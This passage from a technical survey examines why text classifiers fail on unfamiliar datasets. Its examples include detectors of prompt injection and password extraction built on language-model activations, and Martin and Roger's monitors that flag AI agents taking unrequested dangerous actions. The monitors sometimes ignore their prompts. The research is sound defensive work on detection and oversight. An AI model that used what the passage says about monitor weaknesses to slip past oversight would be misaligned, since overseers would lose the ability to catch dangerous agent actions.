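For example, if a weight of 2.0 falls to 0.06 when Jayavibhav is left out, and falls less when any other dataset is left out, retention is 0.06/2.0, or 0.03. A negative value means that the weight changed sign. Fomin counts features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama and 22 for Gemma 3 27B. These counts depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the count would be 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

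Low retention shows that a feature's weight depends on one dataset, but the feature may still be legitimate. Six of Llama's 14 features depend on Mosscap, where every prompt comes with the same system message about a secret password. A feature that recognises this message is a shortcut, but one that recognises genuine attempts to extract a password would also lose its weight without Mosscap, because the other datasets contain few or no such attempts.

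When Fomin removed the 14 features, average AUROC on the mixed-class datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. If these features had caused the poor transfer, removing them should have raised the score. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. David and Fomin (2026) go further in *Prompted to Discriminate*, stating that shortcuts do not causally account for it.

The result rules out the explanation that a few bad features cause the failure. Shortcuts could still be responsible, because thousands of other features remain and many of them may also reveal the source. A stronger test would change the source cues while keeping the request the same, for instance by putting harmless questions into Mosscap's format.

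A plausible alternative explanation is that the training data lacked similar prompts. When Fomin left both datasets of harmful requests out of training, instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Akhi's results on encoded attacks also suggest this, since the classifier detected few of them until it was trained on some examples.

Standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their sources didn't close the gap either. Fomin tried seven, the last of them on Gemma and the others on Llama:

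| Correction | Change in leave-one-dataset-out score, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Training features to hide the source from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless examples | −0.1 to 0.0 |
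| Removing the 22 low-retention features | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 source directions is the most informative attempt. Removing 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points on average, so the source directions must also carry information that helps detect attacks. Removing the source directions raised the score by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent, which contains injections in the output of software tools. If the same directions encode both a prompt's source and whether it is malicious, deleting them removes some useful information along with the shortcut.

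David and Fomin had more success when they appended a short instruction to classify the input and read the language model's activations after it. This raised average leave-one-dataset-out AUROC by up to about four points compared with no instruction. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign" on two of the three models, so the improvement in ranking seems to come from asking for a classification at all.

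## Exam questions: whether large language models transfer better

Bloom's taxonomy, published in 1956, sorts exam questions by the kind of thinking they demand. The revised version has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Teachers use it to check that an exam tests more than memory, but labelling a large question bank by hand is slow. The right label can also depend on the course. A question about why a program never stops running tests memory if the lecturer gave the answer in class, and analysis if students have to work it out.

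Large language models did better than small fine-tuned models on most of the unfamiliar datasets in BOSS, and also in the hate-speech checklist study. A study of exam questions allows a closer look at why, because it tested both kinds of model on the same five datasets.

### Five collections of questions

*Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (Faraji, Molavi and colleagues, 2026) used 4,179 questions from five datasets. People wrote the questions in four of them, and a language model wrote those in the fifth, Scaria. Some datasets used the original version of Bloom's taxonomy, so the researchers converted all labels to the revised version. For each dataset, they fine-tuned BERT on 80% of the questions, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on the other four datasets. The scores are weighted F1, the average of each class's F1 weighted by class size.

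| Trained on | Yahya | Sangodiah | Mohammed | Gani | Scaria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahya (600 questions) | **0.84** | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Sangodiah (415) | 0.47 | **0.80** | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Mohammed (126) | 0.46 | 0.37 | **0.76** | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Gani (1,200) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.59 | **0.91** | 0.52 |
| Scaria (1,838) | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | **0.84** |

BERT scores between 0.76 and 0.91 on the diagonal and between 0.31 and 0.76 elsewhere, an average drop of 0.28. The Mohammed row is the worst, probably because BERT was trained on only about 100 questions there.

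The study's simpler baseline is a support vector machine that uses word frequencies and gives verbs extra weight. It averages 0.76 on the diagonal and 0.51 elsewhere. Its drop of 0.25 is slightly smaller than BERT's, but BERT's average is higher in both settings.

BERT's smallest drop, 0.04, comes when it is trained on Sangodiah (0.80) and tested on Gani (0.76). The study did not test remedies such as training on combined datasets. Faraji and colleagues suggest that Sangodiah already covers the variety of questions in Gani, since the drop in the other direction is much larger, at 0.23. Most of this asymmetry disappears when scores on the same test set are compared. BERT scores 0.15 lower on Gani when trained on Sangodiah instead of Gani, and 0.12 lower on Sangodiah when trained on Gani instead of Sangodiah. The two datasets are therefore fairly close in both directions. One likely reason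 is that Sangodiah also co-authored the Gani dataset, so the two may share labelling habits or even questions.

### Prompting with no source dataset

Faraji and colleagues also gave the questions to GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini with five different prompts. The simplest contained only the question and a request for its Bloom level. Two others added random examples from the dataset being tested, three per level in one and ten per level in the other. For the last two, teaching experts chose up to ten examples per level, and for one of these they also listed the verbs typical of each level in that dataset. The prompt with the verbs worked best.

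| Tested on | BERT, same dataset | BERT, average of other sources | BERT, best other source | GPT-5, question only | GPT-5, best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahya | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Sangodiah | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Mohammed | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gani | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Scaria | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

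Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scores 0.17 to 0.24 higher than BERT's average when BERT is trained on other sources. It also beats BERT trained on the best of those sources on every dataset except Gani, where it scores 0.01 lower. GPT-5-mini averages 0.71 without examples, compared with 0.74 for GPT-5.

Comparing the best prompt with transferred BERT is unfair because the prompt contains up to 60 labelled questions from the target dataset and BERT saw none. The models also classified every question in each dataset, and the paper does not mention excluding those used as examples. Sixty questions would be almost half of the Mohammed dataset. Copying their labels would have raised GPT-5's score there by about 0.11 if its performance on the other questions stayed the same. Ten random examples per level raised it by only 0.03, so copying probably wasn't widespread.

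Faraji and colleagues attribute BERT's drop to the subjectivity of Bloom labels, but the scores without examples suggest that this is only part of the explanation. GPT-5 received no information about who had labelled the questions, yet it scored at least 0.71 on all five datasets. No single way of labelling could have done that if the teachers' definitions conflicted badly. Much of BERT's fall from 0.83 to 0.55 must therefore have other causes, such as wording peculiar to a course. Adding examples and verbs raised the average score from 0.74 to 0.81, which is a rough measure of how much it helps to know the target dataset's conventions.

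Prompting doesn't guarantee good results. Kumar, Gulwani and Singh (2025), in *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy*, prompted four older models to classify 600 labelled sentences. GPT-4o-mini classified 73% correctly, Gemini 1.5 Pro 72%, Claude 3.5 Haiku 58% and Llama 3.1 42%. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on part of the same dataset reached about 83%.

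### Fine-tuning a large model on one dataset

A model that only receives a prompt can't learn shortcuts from a source dataset. Fine-tuning a large model brings that risk back, so any improvement in transfer has to come from what the model learned before fine-tuning.

In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues tested this on implicit hate speech. They fine-tuned three generative models of seven or eight billion parameters, as well as embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that related texts get similar vectors. The table shows macro F1 after training on the Implicit Hate Corpus, a set of tweets from extremist accounts. The RoBERTa row comes from an earlier paper whose training method, LAHN, was designed to improve transfer.

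| Model | Implicit Hate Corpus | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa with LAHN | **0.806** | 0.640 | 0.495 | 0.645 |
| Llama 3 8B | **0.784** | 0.601 | 0.542 | 0.634 |
| Gemma 7B | **0.778** | 0.645 | 0.552 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3 8B | **0.770** | 0.640 | 0.567 | 0.714 |
| Stella (embedding, 1.5B) | **0.797** | 0.726 | 0.632 | 0.802 |
| NV-Embed (embedding, 7B) | **0.812** | 0.770 | 0.726 | 0.848 |

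All six models score within about four points of each other on held-out tweets, but on ToxiGen, NV-Embed scores 20 points higher than RoBERTa and 21 higher than Llama.

Among the embedding models, the larger ones transferred better, but size alone can't explain the results in the table, because Llama is larger than NV-Embed. NV-Embed is a generative model, Mistral 7B, with further training on which texts belong together, as WRAP had in argument mining. This training seems to matter, because even when Cheremetiev and colleagues froze NV-Embed and trained only a small classifier on top, it scored 0.766 on ToxiGen, higher than any of the fine-tuned generative models.

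The generative models may also have done poorly because their learning rate was thirty times Stella's, which could have damaged useful features. In Girón and colleagues' hate-speech experiments, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B transferred far better than BERT, so the poor results here don't show that generative models of this size transfer badly in general.

The comparison with RoBERTa is somewhat unfair on DynaHate, because annotators wrote the DynaHate examples to fool a RoBERTa classifier. The comparison also depends on the source dataset. After training on SBIC, a collection of offensive social media posts, the smallest embedding model, E5, scored 0.587 on the Implicit Hate Corpus, while RoBERTa with LAHN scored 0.641.

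A large model can also perform worse after fine-tuning than with only a prompt. *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) tested a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on HatEval's official test set, which differs from HatEval's training data. The model had a macro F1 of 58.1 with only a prompt and 55.7 after fine-tuning on that training data. GPT-5-mini scored 66.8 with only a prompt.

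### Where the small encoder still wins

Edman and colleagues' main model, HIPPO, is the same Qwen3 trained on 36 English hate-speech datasets rewritten as instructions. They tested it on 17 tasks from nine of these datasets and compared its results with the best published result for each. Thirteen of those published results came from BERT-style models or ensembles of them.

| System | Average score on 17 tasks |
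| --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, prompt only | 50.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompt only | 55.3 |
| HIPPO, trained without the target dataset | 56.4 |
| Best published result for each task | 68.5 |
| HIPPO, trained on all datasets | 70.3 |

HIPPO scores slightly higher than the specialists when it has training data from the target dataset, and 12 points lower when it doesn't. Edman and colleagues argue that HIPPO can generalise to new tasks in a way that BERT-style specialists can't, but they didn't test any encoder on a dataset left out of its training. The results do show that a small encoder trained on the target dataset is hard to beat by prompting a large language model. On HateXplain, for example, a fine-tuned BERT scored 69.9 and GPT-5-mini scored 40.8.

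Fine-tuned encoders have a more doubtful win in fact-checking. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine systems on four datasets. On ClimateCheck, which contains social media claims about the climate, two fine-tuned encoders had macro F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.61, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.45 without evidence and 0.32 with retrieved scientific abstracts. But the encoders had trained on ClimateCheck itself, and they saw only the claims, without evidence. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that a claim's label can largely be predicted from its wording, as it could from the hypotheses in language inference. On SciFact, where wording helps less, the encoders scored 0.42 and 0.44, while a system that retrieves evidence scored 0.70.

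A stronger language model may remove even this advantage. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.60 on ClimateCheck from the claims alone, with no training on the dataset, though this test used only 55 claims. But prompted models can also fail badly. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 24% of ClimateFEVER claims correctly, no better than guessing, because it answered "refutes" more than 85% of the time.

The case for encoders is clearer when labelled data is plentiful and the test text resembles the training text. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on four standard datasets and prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best encoder scored higher on news topics (macro F1 of 94.6 against 91.4) and encyclopedia categories (99.4 against 98.8), tied on short film reviews, and scored lower on full-length ones (94.8 against 96.5). All four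 tests used held-out examples from the datasets the encoders were trained on.

Classifying a million short reviews cost $7.79 with BERT, $192 with GPT-4o and $327 with Claude, at January 2026 prices and with no examples in the prompts. The median response times were 147, 377 and 1,394 milliseconds. On full-length reviews, however, BERT took 480 milliseconds on two virtual processors, while GPT-4o took 345.

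Larger fine-tuned models are also slower and need more memory. Cheremetiev and colleagues found that E5 processed 1,225 texts per second and NV-Embed processed 184. NV-Embed needed 62 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 12 for E5.

### Stating the definition in the prompt

A prompt can include the target dataset's labelling rules, which an ordinary BERT-style classifier cannot use. A large language model may therefore do better on that dataset without having learned a more general version of the task.

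Some low scores in Edman and colleagues' results may be partly due to a rule that none of the prompts stated. One HatEval task includes deciding whether a hateful tweet has a target. HatEval counts only attacks on individuals, while some other datasets also count attacks on groups. HIPPO scored 29.3 on this task when trained without HatEval and 80.0 when trained with it, and GPT-5-mini scored 35.0. Nobody tested whether adding the rule to the prompts would have narrowed the gap.

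A prompt can also state a rule that the dataset doesn't follow. Usmanova and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether the evidence supports or refutes each claim. On 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection from fact-checking websites, accuracy was 81% with no evidence, 38% with retrieved evidence and 87% with the evidence chosen by annotators. They attribute the low accuracy with retrieved evidence to poor retrieval. The wording of the prompt probably lowered it further, because under that prompt "not enough information" is the right answer when the retrieved evidence is irrelevant, even if the dataset labels the claim false.

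Fine-tuning can make a language model worse at following instructions in a new prompt. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained language models on several classification tasks, each with its own prompt. This improved performance on related new tasks. But when a new prompt asked for a completely different classification of the same kind of text, the models could fail to follow it. Adding general instruction-following examples to the training data reduced the problem.

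### Whether the model has seen the test

As in the earlier comparisons, the large models' pretraining data may have included the test datasets. Edman and colleagues distinguish two forms of this contamination. The pretraining data may have included only the texts, which is likely for any dataset taken from social media, or both the texts and their labels. The second form is more serious because the model can then recall answers.

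A model can learn the labels in a fact-checking dataset without training on the dataset itself. Claude Opus 4.8 may have been trained on the articles in which fact-checkers published their verdicts on the AVeriTeC claims. Its 81% accuracy without evidence could therefore reflect general knowledge, memory of those verdicts, or both.

The Bloom datasets are all older than GPT-5, so its training data could have included them too. GPT-5 doesn't seem to have simply recalled the labels, since its scores stay between 0.71 and 0.76 without examples and rise when the prompt explains the target dataset's conventions, but partial recall could still have raised them. Cheremetiev and colleagues found no mention of the hate-speech datasets in the published training details of their embedding models, but this doesn't rule out contamination in the underlying models, such as Mistral 7B, whose pretraining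 data are not public.

Comparing versions of one model reduces the problem because they share the same pretraining. HIPPO scored six points higher than the prompted Qwen3 without training on the target dataset, and this gain is therefore better evidence of transfer than GPT-5's lead over BERT. A cleaner test of GPT-5 would use exam questions that teachers wrote and labelled after its training data was collected.

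## Training on several datasets: when it helps and when it does not

Training on several datasets at once raised the average score in argument mining, but in detecting AI-generated text it clearly helped on only one of four benchmarks. The two-feature example from the first section shows how combining datasets can remove a shortcut, and when it does not.

### Pooling in the two-feature example

In that example, a real signal points to the correct label 85% of the time in any corpus, and a shortcut points to it 95% of the time in the source corpus. If a developer adds an equal amount of text from a second corpus, where the shortcut is right only 50% of the time, the shortcut is right 72.5% of the time across the pool. Its weight falls from 2.94 to ln(0.725/0.275) = 0.97, while the signal's weight stays at 1.73. The best classifier now follows the signal whenever the two conflict and scores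 85% on both corpora. Pooling raises accuracy by 35 points on the second corpus but lowers it by 10 on the source, so a developer who looked only at held-out source data would think pooling had made the classifier worse.

The signal outweighs the shortcut only if the shortcut is right less than 85% of the time in the pooled data, which requires more than 22% of the texts to come from the second corpus. With 90,000 source texts and 10,000 from the second corpus, the shortcut still outweighs the signal, with a weight of 2.25.

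Pooling also fails if the corpora share the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 80% of the time in the second corpus, it is right 87.5% of the time in a pool with equal amounts of both. Its weight is then 1.95, which is still larger than the signal's.

The classifier can also keep using the shortcut if it can tell which corpus a text comes from. It can give the shortcut a weight of 2.94 on texts that look like the source and zero on the rest. This gives an average accuracy of 90% on the pool, compared with 85% for the signal alone, and a lower loss, so training favours it. BERT can do this, unlike a linear model with one weight per feature, and corpora usually differ enough in style and subject for BERT to tell them apart.

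| Training data | Source corpus | Second corpus | New corpus, shortcut uninformative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source only | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal pool, shortcut right 50% of the time in second corpus | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Equal pool, shortcut right 80% of the time in second corpus | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| As in the second row, but the classifier recognises the corpora | 95% | 85% | 50% if the texts look like the source, 85% if they look like the second corpus |

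The classifier in the last row does as well as possible on held-out data from both corpora, so only testing it on a corpus left out of training can reveal the problem.

### Reading comprehension as classification

The best evidence on pooling datasets comes from reading comprehension, where a model must mark the answer to a question in a given passage. BERT reads the question and passage as one sequence, and a small added layer computes two scores from each token's vector, one for the answer starting there and one for it ending there. A softmax across the passage converts the start scores into probabilities *P*ₛ, and another converts the end scores into *P*ₑ. The model then picks the span from token *i* to token *j* with the highest *P*ₛ(*i*) × *P*ₑ(*j*).

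Extractive question answering is classification with positions as labels. In a passage of 400 tokens, the model chooses among 400 labels for the start of the answer and 400 for the end, and fine-tuning minimises the same cross-entropy loss as in other classification tasks. Shortcuts also work the same way. If a question asks when Marie Curie moved to Paris and the passage contains a single date, a model can answer correctly by marking that date without using the rest of the passage. Because the answer must be a piece of the passage, datasets can differ less in how they define the labels than they can with "hateful" or "argument".

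In *MULTIQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) compared ten reading-comprehension datasets. They fine-tuned BERT-base on 75,000 examples from one large dataset at a time, and also on a mixture of 15,000 examples from each of the five large datasets. One of these, TriviaQA, served as two separate sources, with web snippets or Wikipedia pages as passages. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one on the five smaller datasets.

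| Test dataset | Average of six single sources | Best single source | Mixture of five | Trained on the test dataset's own data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CQ (web search queries) | 28.6 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 30.8 |
| CWQ (multi-step questions) | 15.8 | 19.7 | 18.2 | 27.1 |
| ComQA (questions from an answers site) | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.9 | 51.6 |
| WikiHop (synthetic questions) | 8.9 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 52.9 |
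| DROP (questions about quantities) | 5.1 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 17.9 |
| Average | 16.3 | 21.1 | 20.7 | 36.1 |

The mixture scores 4.4 points higher than the average single source. It nearly matches the best source for each dataset, which a developer could not identify without labelled target data. No single source does as well overall; the best, TriviaQA with web snippets, averages 18.7. The argument-mining study compared training on sixteen datasets with training on a single set one-sixteenth the size, but here the training sets are equally large, so the gain must come from variety.

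Even so, training on the mixture does much worse than training on the target dataset, except on CQ, which has only about 1,300 training questions. Part of the gap comes from the passages alone. With the same training questions, BERT answered TriviaQA questions from Wikipedia pages with a score of 50.1 after training on Wikipedia pages and 43.3 after training on web snippets. When it answered from web snippets, it scored 60.7 after training on snippets and 48.4 after training on Wikipedia pages.

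On WikiHop, the main obstacle was probably the wording of the questions, which are database entries rather than sentences. Further fine-tuning on at most 15,000 WikiHop examples raised the mixture-trained BERT's score from 11.7 to 50.5, slightly below the 52.9 that BERT reached without the mixture. On the other four small datasets, training on the mixture before the target dataset improved the final score by 0.8 to 11.8 points, most on CQ.

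### More datasets or more examples

Talmor and Berant also varied the size of the mixture. Increasing it from 37,000 to 375,000 examples raised the average score on the five small datasets by 3.4 points, from 19.1 to 22.5. This is less than the gain from mixing sources without adding data. The 26% improvement they report is an average of relative gains, including a 79% gain on DROP, where the score rose from 6.3 to 11.3. Training on the mixture of 37,000 examples also beat training on 75,000 examples from any single source.

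The final model, a BERT-large trained on all 375,000 examples, was also less affected by distracting text. On a version of SQuAD with a distracting sentence added to each passage, it answered 66.7% of questions exactly right, compared with 60.4% for a BERT-large trained without the mixture. The variety and quantity of training data both increased, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

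Later in 2019, a competition tested pooling on a larger scale. Ten teams trained systems on the same six datasets and tested them on twelve others (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019, *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*). The organisers' BERT-large baseline had an average F1 of 61.8, where F1 measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. The winning system reached 72.5.

All the teams had the same question-answering data, so the winner's lead must have come mainly from something else. The three best systems with published descriptions had replaced BERT with XLNet, a newer pretrained network, and the winner combined XLNet with another network, ERNIE 2.0. Changes to how the datasets were mixed had smaller effects. One team improved its results by using fewer examples from two trivia datasets that transferred poorly, and another found that shuffling all six datasets together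 worked better than training on them one after another.

The organisers also fine-tuned their baseline separately on each of six test datasets, using between 674 and 2,948 examples per dataset, and its average F1 rose by 4.6 points. The winner, without this fine-tuning, scored 11.5 points higher than the original baseline on the same datasets. Better pretraining therefore helped more than a small amount of target data, at least among the networks of 2019.

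### Pooled hate-speech datasets

Pooling is harder to evaluate for hate speech because the datasets define it differently. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, combined 13 datasets, keeping only English tweets and removing near-duplicates. They converted all the labels to "hateful" or "not hateful" using separate rules for each dataset. For example, tweets from a dataset of offensive language counted as hateful only if they insulted a group.

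They compared training on the full pool of 58,213 tweets with training on the best single dataset for each model, and with training on a mixture of the same size as that dataset. The table shows macro F1 averaged over 12 test sets, which leaves out the thirteenth dataset, where every tweet is hateful. TimeLMs is a RoBERTa model further pretrained on tweets.

| Model | Best single dataset | Mixture of the same size | Full pool |
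| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 57.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 |
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 |
| TimeLMs | 61.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 |
| BERTweet | 58.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 |

The pool includes training tweets from every test dataset, so these scores show that one classifier can handle 12 datasets reasonably well, but not how it would do on an unfamiliar one.

The advantage of the small mixture also depends heavily on one dataset, DEAP, which covers prejudice against East Asians. RoBERTa scored 17.5 on DEAP after training on the best single dataset and 53.2 after training on the mixture. But 97% of the DEAP test tweets are hateful, and a classifier that labeled every tweet hateful would score 49. Without DEAP, the mixture has no advantage for RoBERTa or TimeLMs, but it still raises BERT's score by about two points and BERTweet's by 7.5.

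Antypas and Camacho-Collados also collected new tweets from two international awareness days in 2022. All four models did better on these tweets after training on the small mixture than after training on the full pool. RoBERTa scored 78.3 when trained on 1,146 tweets and 56.2 when trained on all 58,213. Half the tweets in the small mixture were hateful, compared with less than a third of the pool, which probably made the classifiers more likely to label a tweet hateful. The result therefore doesn't show that less data is better. The new test set also had only 171 usable tweets, 20 of them hateful, and a single annotator.

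### Many tasks in one classifier

Pooling can also combine different tasks. Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2023) do this in *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* by rewriting every task as natural language inference. The text becomes the premise and each label becomes a hypothesis. To find the topic of a sentence about raising tariffs, the classifier estimates the probability that the sentence entails "This text is about economy" and the probability that it entails "This text is about welfare", then chooses the label with the higher probability. A new task requires only new hypotheses, although the classifier must run once for each label.

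"Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference" fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 on about 885,000 inference pairs and 51,731 texts from 28 other datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, toxicity, topics and spam. Each of those texts appeared twice, once with the correct hypothesis (a sentence stating its label) and once with a random wrong one. The paper tested transfer by training 28 versions of the classifier, each without a different one of the 28 datasets. On the omitted datasets, these versions performed on average 9.4% better than a classifier trained only on inference pairs.

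The additional texts made the training set only about 12% larger, so their variety probably mattered more than their number. Laurer and colleagues had more than a million such texts but kept at most 500 per class, because in their experience diversity and quality matter more than quantity. Training a classifier on all the texts would have tested this directly, but they do not report doing so. The 9.4% measures transfer to new datasets more than to new tasks. When they left out one set of reviews, for example, the training data still included several others.

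The extra tasks made performance worse on a few datasets, including a collection of financial news phrases labelled positive, negative or neutral. Other sentiment datasets in the mixture had no neutral class, and Laurer and colleagues suspect that this led the smaller DeBERTa to predict "neutral" too rarely. The larger DeBERTa did not have this problem.

To reduce such conflicts, some hypotheses named the type of text, as in "This app review text expresses positive sentiment". The classifier can then apply different rules to app reviews and film reviews. This helps if the datasets define their labels differently, but it also makes it easier for the classifier to keep a separate shortcut for each dataset, as in the last row of the two-feature table.

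Martin and Roger tested how well Qwen3 language models could spot AI agents taking dangerous actions that nobody had requested. Training on requests for help with cyberattacks improved performance 75% as much as training on agent transcripts did. Training on less similar tasks generally helped less. Adding cyberattack examples to some agent transcripts still helped even when the examples outnumbered the transcripts 14 to 1.

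A corpus that small would hardly have affected the result in the two-feature example. Here, each task has its own prompt, so the model can learn from the cyberattack examples without applying their exact rule to the agents.

The trained models failed to follow their prompts in two ways. After training on cyberattacks, one model also flagged chemical hazards and misinformation, even though the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. When asked whether the user was French, it still flagged the cyberattack requests. In training, these texts had always come with the same question, so the model could ignore the question without losing accuracy.

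Mixing in general-instruction data reduces these failures but can also weaken the classification training. In one experiment, the classification data had 3,000 examples with one scored token each, while the instruction data had 200,000 examples averaging 4,000 tokens. When the two datasets were shuffled together, the instruction tokens dominated the loss and most of the benefit of the classification training disappeared. Training on the classification data first preserved that benefit. A dataset's influence in a mixture therefore depends on its share of the loss, which can be very different from its share of the examples.

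### What a mixture can lose

Joint training may also discard useful patterns. In *DEER*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one RoBERTa detector of AI-generated text on two domains and a specialist detector on each domain. The specialists caught more texts in their own domains than the joint detector did. On an unseen domain, the joint detector did well but missed some texts that a specialist caught. Ma and colleagues conclude that joint training dilutes knowledge specific to each domain.

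The results in the familiar domains support this, and the two-feature example predicts a similar loss when pooling removes a useful shortcut. The result on the unseen domain is weaker evidence because any two detectors make somewhat different mistakes, as the 100 BERTs did even with identical training data. Two specialists will therefore always catch some texts that a third detector misses. Comparing the specialists with several joint detectors trained from different random seeds would have been fairer.

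In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues tested whether a developer could choose the right specialist for each text. They trained five specialists and looked at unseen texts that only some of the five classified correctly. The specialist from the most similar domain was often wrong, so similarity in style is an unreliable guide to which training data will help.

The DEER detector adds small networks called experts to RoBERTa. Some experts learn from a single domain and others from all of them, and another network learns which domain's experts to use for each text. On five unseen domains, DEER had an average F1 of 85.7, compared with 79.9 for plain RoBERTa. But choosing the domain at random still gave 84.2, and using only the experts trained on all domains gave 83.5, so most of the gain doesn't depend on matching each text to the right training domain.

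### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the pool, so large datasets have the most influence. Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the highest loss of any group instead:

min_θ max_*g* *L*_*g*(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and *L*_*g* is the average loss on group *g*.

In the two-feature example, worst-group training with each corpus as a group gives the shortcut no weight. A classifier that uses only the signal has a loss of 0.42 on both corpora. That is the minimum for the second corpus, so giving the shortcut any weight would raise the loss there. This holds even if the second corpus supplies only 1% of the pool, whereas ordinary training needs 22%.

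Training on several datasets doesn't help if they all share the same shortcut. It also fails if the classifier can tell the datasets apart, because it can then use the shortcut only on texts that resemble the dataset where it works, without affecting its loss on the other. If one dataset has many wrong labels, its loss will stay high and dominate the training.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested worst-group training with BERT on MNLI in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They grouped examples by label and by whether they contained a negation, rather than by dataset. Negations such as "never" often signal contradiction in MNLI. The smallest group, entailments with a negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

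| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, until the loss is near zero | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Worst-group, until the loss is near zero | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With long training, BERT classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce and the two methods gave nearly the same result. Stopping early left some training errors, which worst-group training could then reduce in the worst-performing group.

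Gains from worst-group training vary between studies. In *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022), it raised BERT's accuracy on the worst MNLI group only from 66.6% to 70.3%. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.3% to 65.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. Invariant risk minimisation, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, trains a model to use features for which the same classification layer is best in every group. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.6% on MNLI and 67.8% on CivilComments.

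A developer also has to define the right groups in advance. The usual evaluation on CivilComments uses 16 groups, which combine the toxicity label with each of eight demographic identities. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added groups for pairs of identities, making 72, and worst-group accuracy fell for every method, including group DRO. Some drop was likely, since the 72 groups include the original 16 and adding groups can't raise the minimum. All these experiments measure performance on rare groups within a dataset, so they don't show that worst-group training helps on a new dataset.

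### Hiding the source

Domain-adversarial training tries to stop a network from recognising which dataset an example comes from. Lee, Kim and Park (2019), in *Domain-agnostic Question-Answering with Adversarial Training*, applied it to the six MRQA training datasets. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to identify the source dataset from BERT's summary vector. At the same time, they trained BERT to answer questions while making the discriminator's output as close as possible to an even guess. BERT's loss was

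*L*_QA + λ · KL(*U* ‖ *P*),

where *L*_QA is the usual loss for the start and end positions, *P* is the discriminator's probabilities for the six datasets, and *U* gives each dataset a probability of 1/6. The KL divergence is zero when *P* equals *U* and grows as the discriminator becomes more confident. Training alternated between the two networks, and λ = 0.01 worked best.

In the two-feature example, successful adversarial training would stop the classifier from using a different rule for each corpus, but not from using a shortcut that the corpora share. The gains on real data were small. Average F1 on six unseen datasets rose from 54.6 to 56.2, with slight losses on two of them, and exact matches rose from 43.9% to 44.1%. On the competition's test data, Fisch and colleagues report a gain of 1.9 F1 points for BERT-base but only 0.4 for BERT-large. *QAGAN* (2022), a later attempt at the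 same approach, found no considerable improvement in its first experiments.

Hiding the source can also remove useful information, as Fomin's experiments with malicious prompts suggested. For AI-generated text, Ma and colleagues tested EAGLE, a detector that combines adversarial training with a method for grouping similar texts. Its average F1 on the five unseen domains was 79.3, no better than plain RoBERTa's 79.9.

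## Building datasets differently, and training around known shortcuts

Pooling datasets removes a shortcut only if at least one of them lacks it. Researchers have also tried to weaken shortcuts directly, by collecting examples differently or by changing the training loss so that a known shortcut helps the classifier less. Most of this work uses language inference, where the shortcuts are well documented.

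### Minimal edits that reverse the label

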